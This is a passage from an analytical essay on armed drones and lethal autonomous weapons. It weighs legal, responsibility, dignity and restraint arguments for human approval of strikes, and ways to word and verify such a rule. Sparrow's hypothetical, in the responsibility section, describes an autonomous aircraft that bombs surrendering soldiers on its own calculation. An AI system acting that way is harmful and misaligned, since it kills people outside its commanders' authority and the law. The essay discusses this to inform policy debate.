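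As Heyns summarised the argument, a non-human decision to kill is inherently arbitrary, so every resulting death violates the right to life. In support, he cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires a combatant "to be commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principle of humanity in cases that the treaties do not cover.

Neither text gives Asaro's reading much support. The Hague phrase comes from a list of conditions that militias must meet to count as lawful fighters, and a general who sends out a drone is a person in command. The Martens Clause is too vague to establish who must approve which strikes.

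What armed forces already do also counts against Asaro's argument. Heyns listed weapons already in use in 2013, among them the American Phalanx gun, which automatically detects and fires at missiles and aircraft approaching a ship, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radars by itself. Asaro suggests that negotiators could debate exemptions for anti-missile defences and other borderline cases. But exempting these weapons from a future treaty would not explain why governments think current law allows them.

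Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that existing law seemed, at least at first glance, to cover autonomous weapons adequately. Armies may not use these weapons without first showing that they can distinguish civilians from combatants and respect proportionality. In principle, a machine could pass this test of performance without anyone approving its individual attacks.

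Arkin's reading fits the treaties better. Even Asaro calls human review of a machine's decision to kill a moral requirement, but a legal one only "in many important instances". The law seems to require that a person makes the judgements, possibly well before the strike. It must also limit how long before, since such judgements go out of date.

Campaigners who want a human to approve every strike are asking for a new rule, and they need reasons beyond existing law.

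### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that fighting a just war requires being able to hold someone responsible for the deaths. He wrote that an army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin and leaves grieving relatives with no answer about who killed their loved ones and why. He also argued that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. If both claims are true, it is wrong to use the weapon, however accurate it is.

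To defend the other premise, Sparrow imagined an artificially intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considered three candidates for blame:

- **The designers.** They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they could not have predicted what it would do, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
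- **The commander.** He took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But the artillery officer chose the target. The more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the man who sent it.
- **The machine.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that other people would recognise as suffering. Sparrow doubted that any machine would ever meet that condition.

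He compared such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be blamed.

The same problem arises in criminal law. Heyns explained that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it and failed to prevent or punish it. An officer who cannot understand a weapon's programming may have had no way of knowing what it would do. The victims' families could try to sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so from another country, often without the money for a lawyer.

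The natural reply is that people decide to deploy weapons and can answer for that decision. Arkin argues that because robots have no moral agency, a human must always bear responsibility for them, as for any other weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Heyns mentioned further possibilities, such as recording every lethal operation and reviewing all the footage, dividing responsibility among several people, or relying more on state responsibility. Some philosophers reject Sparrow's problem altogether. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, and *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects Sparrow's argument as it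 would apply to drones.

It is unclear why a general who signs a "blank cheque", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a drone does, would become guilty of its actions. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. The offer would still be useful, because a general who expected to be prosecuted for anything a drone did would have a strong motive to control it closely.

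A more serious problem with applying Sparrow's argument in 2026 is that he was writing about much more intelligent machines. The aircraft in his example has its own reasons for acting and revises its beliefs. He wrote that weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia is somewhere between the two, but much closer to the simpler kind. If the Ukrainian account is right, somebody sent a device that recognises propane tanks to a petrol station in a city, and it seems fair to blame that person for what followed. Finding that person and putting them on trial would be difficult, as it is with most war crimes.

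A rule requiring approval of each strike would help a little here, since it would identify who approved each attack, but it would not make anyone answer for it. People approved the American strike that killed twelve villagers in Yemen in 2012, and outsiders still do not know what went wrong.

Sparrow expected human approval to solve his problem only in the short to medium term. He thought armies would come under pressure to drop it, because battles are getting faster and the enemy can attack the radio link. He also saw that approval might solve only part of the problem. A fighter pilot may decide to shoot because software has marked an icon as hostile, and Sparrow asked whether we can still blame the pilot if the software was wrong. The same question arises for an officer who approves targets from a computer-generated list, particularly if he has had no chance to check it.

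### Dignity

The dignity argument holds that a person whom a machine selects and kills suffers a wrong he would not suffer if a human had made the decision, even if he is an enemy soldier and the attack breaks no rule about civilians. It assumes that killing someone is acceptable only if a human being has considered that person's life and taken on the burden of ending it. The argument holds that a machine cannot do this because it does not understand what death is.

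Heyns argued that somebody must decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life, and that machines, which lack morality and mortality, should not have power over life and death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", he told the Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He called this an overriding consideration. If it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no degree of technical competence can justify it, even if the machines would save lives overall.

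Asaro draws a similar conclusion from how courts work. A defendant has a right to ask whether a rule fits his case, and to ask someone who can understand the question. In Asaro's view, replacing the judge with a program would destroy that right, even if the program made fewer mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* adds that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy, as well as dignity.

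The hardest objection for the dignity argument to answer is that shells and mines do not deliberate either. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) objected that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response with the same title, argued that the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is an illusion.

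Defenders of the requirement can reply that their arguments also count against mines. Heyns counted the dignity argument among the reasons for banning landmines, and Sparrow had already condemned anti-personnel mines in a 2007 paper because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a wood because enemy infantry are probably in it has thought about a place and a type of enemy, but not about any particular person. Someone who sends an autonomous drone to search the same wood has thought about the same things. Heyns (2017) later accepted that people remain in the "wider" decision-making loop when they use autonomous weapons. If thinking about the wood is enough for the gunner, proponents of the dignity argument need to explain why it is not enough for the person who sends the drone. One possible answer is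 that the drone, unlike a shell, picks out an individual and pursues him. That difference is real, but I suspect it would lead few soldiers to prefer being shelled.

Victims may also care more about being spared than about who considered their deaths. Suppose a human crew attacking a militia's headquarters would kill five civilians and an autonomous drone would kill two. Choosing the crew for the sake of dignity would kill three more civilians, who could reasonably object. Heyns saw this consequence and accepted it, but others have not. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) discusses several critics who think opponents of the weapons should rely less on dignity.

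This argument does have the advantage that better software does not weaken it. The argument will probably persuade people who already feel there is something terrible about being hunted by a machine, but few others.

### Restraint

Soldiers sometimes do not kill when they could, because they hesitate, disobey, or notice that the man in front of them has dropped his rifle. The argument from restraint is that this reluctance saves lives, that machines do not have it, and that armies should therefore keep a person involved in each killing. Common Dreams (2013) reported Heyns's example of a surrendering soldier, whom a human can recognise as someone to treat more leniently. Heyns also worried that even if engineers built machines that never behaved worse than the law allows, those machines would never show mercy beyond what it demands.

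Refusal matters to whole societies as well as to individual victims. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs police officers or soldiers to fire on the crowd, and some may refuse. Heyns noted that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

Requiring human approval also limits the scale of killing, because there are only so many people to give it. If an officer spends five minutes on each target, approving attacks by a thousand drones takes more than 80 hours of officers' time. Armies regard this limit as a defect, and some argue that the delay leads to more deaths, but many campaigners consider it one of the rule's benefits.

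Arkin begins his reply with soldiers' behaviour in war, which he calls dismal. They take revenge for dead friends, give the enemy dehumanising names, panic, and sometimes enjoy the power. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It feels neither fear nor anger. It may also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have led the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

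Arkin thinks there might be a moral duty to use such machines if they did spare more civilians. Heyns took the possibility seriously and mentioned a legal duty too. He also agreed that robots would not rape, and would not torture anyone unless programmed to.

Arkin is more cautious than people who cite him sometimes suggest. His laboratory, which the US Army partly funded, had built only a prototype tested in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". He expected that ethical machines would take a long time to develop and would suit narrow tasks in wars between states better than fighting insurgents. His argument does not justify a cheap drone that attacks whatever resembles a stored picture of a truck. He supported a moratorium and said he was not averse to an outright ban.

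Asaro has two good answers to the more ambitious version of the claim. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear and panic while leaving a soldier in control. And if software can recognise civilians better than people can, it can advise soldiers. The first answer applies better to a Reaper crew in Nevada than to a small-drone team near the front, which the enemy is trying to kill. Lipa's target in the warehouse was a Russian team of that kind. The second answer depends on soldiers considering the advice properly, which they may not do.

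Comparing an angry soldier with a calm machine also ignores that the machine will be as restrained as its owner wants, and some owners want atrocities. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, similarly criticises the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons as too abstract and idealised. It argues that autonomous violence dehumanises its users as well as their victims, and that making killing authorised and routine weakens moral limits. That seems plausible, but it should also trouble anyone who expects a great deal from an approval rule, because an officer who signs off forty targets a day is also doing authorised, routine killing.

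### How much human control each argument supports

The four arguments support different rules. Restraint has two rows in the table because an individual's reluctance to kill and a society's reluctance to go to war have different implications.

| Argument | Approval of every strike | Human limits set in advance | Strikes by remotely piloted drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Needed where civilians may be near | Enough where civilians are very unlikely | Acceptable if the people deciding are well informed |
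| Responsibility | Useful as a record, but not essential | Enough if a named person answers for the deployment | Acceptable, unless secrecy stops anyone from answering |
| Dignity | Needed where people are the target | Enough for equipment with nobody in or near it | Acceptable if someone really considers the victim |
| Restraint in the act of killing | Not enough, because someone must keep watching | Not enough | Acceptable while the crew can still call off the attack |
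| Restraint in going to war | Helps only by slowing the killing | Helps only if the limits keep the numbers down | Condemned, or at least suspect |

Under the arguments that do support human approval of every strike, a signature alone is not enough. Asaro says that a human in the decision is necessary but not sufficient. The person must also have enough time, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. He writes that someone who presses a button to confirm each target on a scrolling list may be "no better than an automaton". Heyns had the same doubt about supervisors who can only override a machine, since they are out of the loop in practice if it decides in a tiny fraction of a second, on information they cannot see.

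The arguments also differ on whose decision matters. The legal argument concerns the commander's judgement, while the restraint argument concerns whoever is watching the screen and might see a man raise his hands. Lipa's attack on the warehouse satisfies the legal argument fairly well but the restraint argument less well, because nobody could have stopped the drone at the end. Nobody can stop an artillery shell in flight either, so a campaigner who objects to the last few seconds of Lipa's attack on this ground has to explain why shells are acceptable.

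Of these arguments, only the one about restraint in going to war counts seriously against remotely piloted drones themselves. Heyns (2013), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a separate report on drones, accepted that they are not illegal weapons, but shared the abolitionists' worry that they make force easier to use, and added that governments can hide the details from their own public. His April report that year had already questioned the common defence that unmanned weapons are a gentler alternative to sending troops, because if the public would not support an invasion, the real alternative may be to use no force at all. Requiring an officer to approve each missile does not address the worry that drones make force easier to use.

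None of the four arguments justifies limiting the rule to planned strikes. The arguments about legal judgement and restraint are stronger when a target appears suddenly. Outside armed conflict, planning even counts against the attacker. In his September report, Heyns explains that human rights law generally forbids the intentional, premeditated killing of an individual, except when it is the only way to stop an imminent threat to life. If an official takes three weeks to approve such a strike, a human has made the decision, but the threat was probably not imminent.

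## How an authorisation rule could be written and checked

A court applying a rule that no armed drone may kill without human authorisation would need to know what counts as authorisation. In *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, the philosopher Sean Welsh drafted two versions of a new protocol to the CCW. A government that signed either one could say that a human was in the loop, but the drafts require human involvement at different points. Draft A requires it after a weapon selects a target and before it attacks. Draft B uses a "wider loop" that also includes the earlier step of defining what kinds of target the weapon may look for. A drone that hunts for radars by itself would break Draft A, but it could comply with Draft B if a person had defined what counts as a radar.

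### The choices a drafter must make

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for ICRAC by Gubrud and Altmann, proposes that each attack have an accountable commander who decides on it and an accountable operator who controls the weapon. One person may fill both roles. Under this proposal, the commander must hold fire if unable to tell fighters from civilians or weigh the likely harm. The operator must refuse to use a system that could easily attack an unintended target, and neither may blame the equipment afterwards.

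This does not specify a rank, so a sergeant flying a quadcopter could fill both roles. A law could require a higher rank when the expected harm to civilians is greater, as American commands already do. For the most dangerous attacks, it could require approval from several officers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that permits certain classes of attack only after each designated officer's system has separately approved.

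**What the approval covers.** An officer can approve one target, a list, a category such as "any tank", or everything hostile in an area. Broader approvals leave more for the software to decide. The campaign group Article 36 (2013), in a paper on British policy also called *Killer Robots*, asked for control over "individual attacks", but accepted that one attack may include several objects. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects. Hitting twelve tanks in a column on an empty road would presumably count as one attack, but as twelve if each tank were parked in a different village. The law would have to define a single attack, because otherwise a commander could count two hours of hunting as one.

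Even with one target, it can be unclear what counts as choosing it. The US directive uses an operator's "selection" of targets to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether the operator must put a cursor on the target's image or may just say "Go" when only one group appears on the screen, and whether a conscious decision would be enough with a brain-computer interface. They suggested an unmistakable action by the operator to start each attack, and another to select the target whenever it is at all ambiguous.

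Drafters could set a maximum time between approval and impact, but a recent approval can still rest on old information. It would be better to count from the last time somebody saw the target. The right limit also depends on the target, since a car can move and a bunker can't, though people come and go around both.

An expiry time would prevent anything like the 60-day approvals of the Obama years. Blycha and colleagues would fix the area, period and types of target before launch, and have the machine's authority lapse at those limits even if nobody can contact it. A drone whose permission ran out in mid-air would still be carrying explosives, so a drafter would have to require a safe ending, such as a flight home or a crash on open ground, and accept that some drones will fail to manage it.

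Article 36 wanted operators and planners to have adequate information on the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Gubrud and Altmann went further, requiring the commander to have enough information "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data".

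Read literally, Gubrud and Altmann's condition is too strict, because a computer has processed almost any picture that reaches a modern headquarters. But it does directly address computer-generated target lists. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the Israeli system Lavender, which, according to press interviews with Israeli analysts, gives people a risk score based on such things as their phone contacts and frequent changes of address. An officer who saw only a name and a score would fail Gubrud and Altmann's test, and would also fail Article 36's unless he could find out what had produced the score.

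If the law required that someone be able to stop the attack until impact, the drone would need a working link throughout. That would ban terminal guidance whenever the enemy jams the signal, which is when operators need it. A more modest rule would require the crew to watch and be ready to abort for as long as the link lasts. After that, the rule might let the drone continue only towards the object the operator had locked on to, and require it to break off if it lost sight of that object. Such a rule would distinguish Lipa's drone, which kept the warehouse in frame after losing contact, from one that loses contact and then searches for a target.

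**Which defensive uses are exempt.** Nearly everyone accepts that a gun protecting a ship from missiles cannot wait for human authorisation. In June 2013 a British minister told Parliament that a limited number of defensive systems could already operate automatically, with a person setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Gubrud and Altmann would exempt only systems that protect people from incoming projectiles too fast for a human response. They would also require that a person supervise the system, that it leave time for a human decision wherever possible, and that it never attack people.

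Their exemption covers places and vehicles with people in them. It would not cover an unstaffed electricity substation, which is the sort of target that an army under nightly drone attack wants to defend automatically. A looser exemption would be risky because an attacker can describe almost anything as defence. Forces can also wrongly believe they are defending themselves, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they shot down an airliner.

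Here is one way of putting these choices together, with a placeholder for the time limit:

> No person may attack with an armed unmanned aircraft unless a named officer has approved that attack, using images that will be no more than ten minutes old at impact. The approval covers one target, or several that the officer can judge together. It ends if the aircraft loses the target.

This clause would permit Lipa's attack if he or someone above him counted as the named officer. It would ban a drone that searches for its own victims. It would also ban many long-range drone attacks on oil refineries, because the flight takes hours, unless the drafter added a longer time limit for fixed sites with few people nearby. Interceptors would need a separate exemption.

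### Three ways of wording the standard

The clause above is a version of the simplest wording, which requires approval of each strike. Gubrud and Altmann drafted it as a treaty obligation under which a responsible and accountable human being must select the target and decide to attack for each use of force by a robotic weapon. They applied it to both planned and unplanned uses of force, and included non-lethal weapons.

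Campaigners' preferred wording, "meaningful human control", developed out of a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had been more permissive. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

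Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that someone had sent the aircraft out. Article 36 therefore said that setting a mission's parameters was "clearly not sufficient". It required adequate information, a positive action by a human operator to start each attack, and accountability for the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack. Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

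The standard of "meaningful human control" changed as more people adopted it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks", so readers could take it to mean control over weapon systems, over a weapon's critical functions, or over each attack. Control over a weapon system might require only an off switch. By 2016, the phrase had also become part of the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, as one that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Under that definition, a government that claims to have such control can deny that it owns any fully autonomous weapons.

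Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report four elements that scholars have found in most definitions since then:

- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene in what the weapon is doing, and have time to do so.
- Designers have tested the weapon enough to make it predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

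This list does not include a positive action by a person to start each attack. A supervisor who watches ten drones and could stop any of them might satisfy all four elements without approving a single strike. The phrase began as a demand for a human in the loop, who must approve each strike, but it now often describes a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Campaigners who want every strike approved can no longer assume that the phrase covers this.

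American policy uses the third wording. Under *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon directive, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it when they use force. The duty falls on the people who design and buy the weapon, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds a second, "finger on the button" form of control in an earlier version of the directive. But the passage it quotes requires only that a weapon finish its attack within the time its users intended and, if it overruns, either stop or request further instructions.

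### Agreeing without agreeing

Vague terms appeal to diplomats because governments with opposite policies can agree to them. If a treaty required "appropriate" or "meaningful" control without defining it, Russia could ratify the treaty without changing anything, since its version of human control doesn't require anyone to check a target.

People who study autonomous weapons disagree about which ones exist. Hepworth and colleagues think it would be difficult to identify a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. Wood and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and mention the Israeli Harpy. They probably disagree more about the word "autonomous" than about the Harpy. According to the summary of Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons"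 means.

A vague rule can be defended on the grounds that the law of war already contains many vague terms. Article 36 pointed out that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes "excessive", and that the law develops as people argue over such terms and act on them. This defence is fair if people do argue over the terms. Military lawyers have spent decades debating "excessive", using past attacks as examples. They have much less material to work with for "meaningful human control", and governments keep most of the relevant facts secret.

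A requirement that a human approve each strike is much more precise than "meaningful human control", but it would be met by the operator Asaro describes, who presses a button to confirm targets on a scrolling list. A good text would probably need to require approval, which an inspector can check, and also list what the officer must know, so that the approval has some value. The phrase "meaningful human control" could then go in the preamble, where disagreement about it would do less harm.

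### Replacing control with command

Some researchers want to abandon control altogether. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives that tell doctors how to treat patients who can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would specify beforehand what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations, and would remain responsible for it without intervening constantly. The comparison is weak because a patient accepts risks for herself, whereas a commander who signs a directive mostly accepts them on behalf of the people under the drone.

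Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal, meaningful human command, on mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. They argue that human control amounts to micromanagement, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive. Under their proposal, the commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would act on its own within them.

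In their example, which involves no killing, a commander under fire sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle must consult the commander about any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. Partway along the detour, the message gets through and the commander approves.

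This is sensible for an ambulance, and most people would want it to keep going. But suppose the machine is an armed drone with orders to attack vehicles within 500 metres of a crossroads. It detects a suitable truck at 535 metres, which is also 7 per cent over the limit. It cannot contact anyone, its software calculates that the commander would want the truck destroyed, and it fires. The commander's approval a minute later would not help anyone who was in the truck. Any useful authorisation rule has to make the limit final and forbid approval after the fact.

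Hepworth and colleagues present command as a general replacement for control, though they do not claim that their ambulance settles how lethal drones should behave. They respond to worries about accountability by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment, and that the military unit as a whole can answer for the result. But a unit is a poor substitute for an identified person. Mission command among humans also depends on an army being able to court-martial subordinates who exceed their orders, and on mutual trust, which they concede does not apply to machines.

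The proposal nevertheless describes where some armed forces are heading. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Drafters should also copy one feature of the proposal. The ambulance's orders contain numbers, and the vehicle repeats them back before it leaves. A commander who must write down the area, the duration and the conditions for seeking authorisation again will find it harder to claim later that he intended something else.

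### Five attacks under three standards

The table applies each standard as its supporters would probably read it. "Complies" means only that the attack meets that standard. The attack could still be unlawful for other reasons, such as excessive harm to civilians.

| Attack | Approval of each strike | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remotely piloted aircraft strikes a building that its crew has been watching | Complies once the responsible officer approves | Complies if the officer also knows who is probably inside and what the blast would do | Complies |
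| A small drone, locked on to a vehicle by its operator, flies the last 500 metres without a link | Complies, unless the rule also demands a way to call it off | Complies with the 2013 version; doubtful under definitions that require a chance to intervene | Complies |
| A loitering munition attacks any radar it finds in an area for two hours | Breaks the rule, because nobody approves the particular radar | Disputed | Can comply if commanders could judge the area, the time and the type of target beforehand |
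| 60 drones receive a target list | Complies if an officer approves every entry, but unclear if software shares out the targets | Depends on what the officer knows about each entry, and how recently | Can comply |
| An interceptor attacks an incoming drone with nobody aboard | Needs an exemption if it fires by itself, unless the rule covers only lethal attacks | Probably complies if somebody supervises it and has limited where it works | Complies |

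The watched building is an easy case under all three standards, but they differ in what an investigator could ask afterwards. Under bare approval, an investigator could ask only whether the right officer had agreed, while meaningful human control would also allow the question of whether the officer knew about the family on the second floor.

In the attack on the vehicle, much depends on whether the drone hits the vehicle the operator chose. If its software loses a green van behind a tree and then picks up a different green van, the drone carries out an attack the operator did not approve. Wood and colleagues distinguish autonomy used as a fallback when the link fails from weapons whose users set the limits beforehand and leave the final choice to software. They think the main worries about both are reliability and mistakes. That seems right for a locked-on drone, and a drafter could address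 these worries by making the approval end when the drone loses its lock.

The radar case divides people most. Commanders have picked the type of target, and radars are military equipment that can be detected by their transmissions. Article 36 might still object that two radars in different places are two attacks, each requiring separate thought. Stop Killer Robots' treaty could allow the mission if the limits were tight enough, so the size of the area matters. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, which somebody could check quite carefully before launch, but a radius of ten kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres. In two hours, a truck-mounted radar averaging 40 km/h could travel 80 kilometres, so it might drive into the area and park beside a clinic long after anyone had checked.

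An attack consists of more than its target, so approving a list of 60 targets may not authorise every attack on them. Staff estimate the harm to civilians for a particular weapon arriving from a particular direction at a particular time. Suppose the drones divide the targets among themselves, and three whose targets have already been destroyed join the attack on a house. If an officer had approved that house for one drone, he would not have authorised the four explosions. A strict rule would require him to approve the allocation of drones too, or at least a maximum number for each target.

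Drafters need to take care with the word "lethal" when a rule might cover interceptors. An incoming drone has nobody aboard, so a rule about lethal attacks might never apply to shooting one down, although falling wreckage can kill people and the interceptor might mistake a crewed helicopter for a drone. Under the 2013 version of meaningful human control, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. An automatic interceptor meets that condition only if switching it on counts as the action. Makers of loitering munitions will then want the same reading for their weapons, so an explicit exemption for interceptors is safer than a generous reading of the general rule.

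None of the five attacks clearly breaks the "appropriate levels" standard. This may be acceptable in an internal policy that leaves the details to officials, but a legislature that wanted to forbid anything would need firmer wording.

### Proving that a person approved the attack

A treaty requiring human approval of each strike would be hard to verify, because two identical drones could differ only in whether they wait for an operator or attack whatever they recognise. Gubrud and Altmann warned that when a weapon can already find, track and rank targets and needs only a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. The abolitionists' proposed ban on armed drones would largely avoid this problem, since an inspector can see that an armed aircraft has no room for a crew.

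Inspecting a drone's software is not a promising way to check compliance. Gubrud (2014) noted in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-written code is hard to interpret, and that a government might disguise or encrypt it. Few governments would let foreigners read their weapons' software. The aircraft itself gives only partial clues. If it has neither a cockpit nor a radio link, it presumably operates autonomously, but the presence of a radio does not prove that anyone is using it.

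Gubrud's solution was to stop trying to prove that autonomy is absent, and to prove that a human was present at each attack. The 2013 working paper sketched how this could work:

1. The commander and the operator each hold a physical key with an identifying code, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The operator's console stores the images on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
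3. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device beside the console calculates a hash of the record. A hash is a short code derived from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code.
4. The device saves the hash with the exact time. Its designers publish its hardware and software, so Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" rather than a black one.
5. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
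6. Inspectors from an international body visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes.

The state keeps the full record, and the hash doesn't reveal its contents. If somebody later alleges that a drone acted alone, the international body can ask for the record of that attack, recalculate the hash and compare the two hashes. If the console logged the command at 14:03:10 and the weapon fired at 14:03:14, the order of events fits human approval. If the weapon fired first, or its box held no matching hash, the state would need to explain the discrepancy.

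This is a clever way round military secrecy, and it would make an approval hard to invent after a scandal. But it proves only that nobody has altered the record since the attack. An army could still cheat by staging the record at the time, with an operator pressing buttons while the software made the choices. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the command, and soldiers can lend each other keys.

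The record would also provide little evidence of the quality of the decision. It might show that an officer looked at the screen for only four seconds, and a pattern of such approvals would be damning, but it could not show whether he thought about the people on the screen.

The design suits a Reaper better than the drones that now do most of the killing in Ukraine. A Reaper returns with its glass box, but an exploding drone destroys its box along with the target. The console would still show that someone gave a command, but there would be no evidence that the drone obeyed it. Inspectors also couldn't register and visit every aircraft in a country that builds small drones by the million, though they could concentrate on the consoles, which pilots reuse. But a drone that picks its target after losing contact would leave no record of a decision, and its owner could claim that an officer had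 approved the whole area before launch. Whether that counted as a breach would depend on how the rule defined an attack.

Blycha and colleagues propose that the machine check its orders before acting. Staff would register each system, convert the rules of engagement and the mission plan into instructions that a computer can enforce, and load them before take-off. The system would block an attack outside those instructions or refer it to an identified commander, and would record the name of the officer who gave each approval. Their worked example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

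A lock of this kind could enforce a boundary or a time limit quite well, but it could enforce a duty to avoid excessive civilian harm only if someone had turned that judgement into a computable rule. The arguments for human authorisation start from the claim that nobody can do this. The log could also mislead. Blycha and colleagues write that their system applies the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system", so the log might list an officer's name beside an attack he never saw, when all he had signed was that morning's plan. A law that relied on such logs would have to distinguish between approving a plan and approving an attack.

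### Weapons reviews and inspections after an incident

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group took its name, already requires states that have joined the protocol to examine whether each new weapon is lawful. Reviewers check the weapon against the law of armed conflict. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* says they also consider whether its users need special restrictions, training or rules of engagement. If a new law required approval of each strike, reviewers could also test whether the drone waits for approval and what it does when someone jams its communications link.

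Reviewers could catch a badly designed weapon before it hurt anyone, which checking records of past attacks cannot do. But they examine a type of weapon before it is used, so they would not know whether an officer approved a particular strike. States also review their own weapons, usually in private. The campaign group Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain did not publish its reviews, and argued that reviewers could hardly assess weapons properly until the government had defined how much human involvement it required.

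Testing is also difficult and expensive. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, wrote that the assessments need significant technical and financial resources, and recommended that states share information and costs. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its recognition software on more than 800,000 images. Played as a film, that many images would last only a little over nine hours. They may be very well chosen, but a reviewer would have to check, and then test the missile on vehicles and in weather that the images left out.

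Reviews can also go out of date, because a manufacturer can send new software to a drone long after the lawyers have approved it, and the update might let the drone choose its own targets. Blycha and colleagues would tie each review to a registered version of the software and withdraw the drone's authority if the software changed without permission. This would work as long as the drone's owner wanted to comply, but an army that had decided to break the rule could fly unregistered drones.

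Investigators who reach the site of a strike can sometimes learn a lot, as they did from the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia. A more careful manufacturer would have encrypted it, and a bigger explosion might have destroyed its data. Even a perfectly preserved computer may show only what the drone could do, not which mode it was using or whether anyone approved the target. That evidence is usually on the attacker's side of the front, in a console or an officer's memory. With a swarm, investigators might recover the approved list and still be unable to explain why one drone attacked a particular house, since its software may have reasoned in ways that Wood and colleagues call "fully alien" to humans.

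Gubrud and Altmann suggested several other sources of evidence. National laws could oblige soldiers to refuse to take part in forbidden attacks and to report them. An independent organisation could monitor compliance, as one already does for landmines and cluster munitions. Intelligence agencies might notice the large trials that a sophisticated autonomous weapon would need, but this seems less likely than it did in 2013, because manufacturers now test cheap drones in combat, where tests attract little attention. A soldier who was present when his unit switched to automatic mode would be a better source, if the law protected him.

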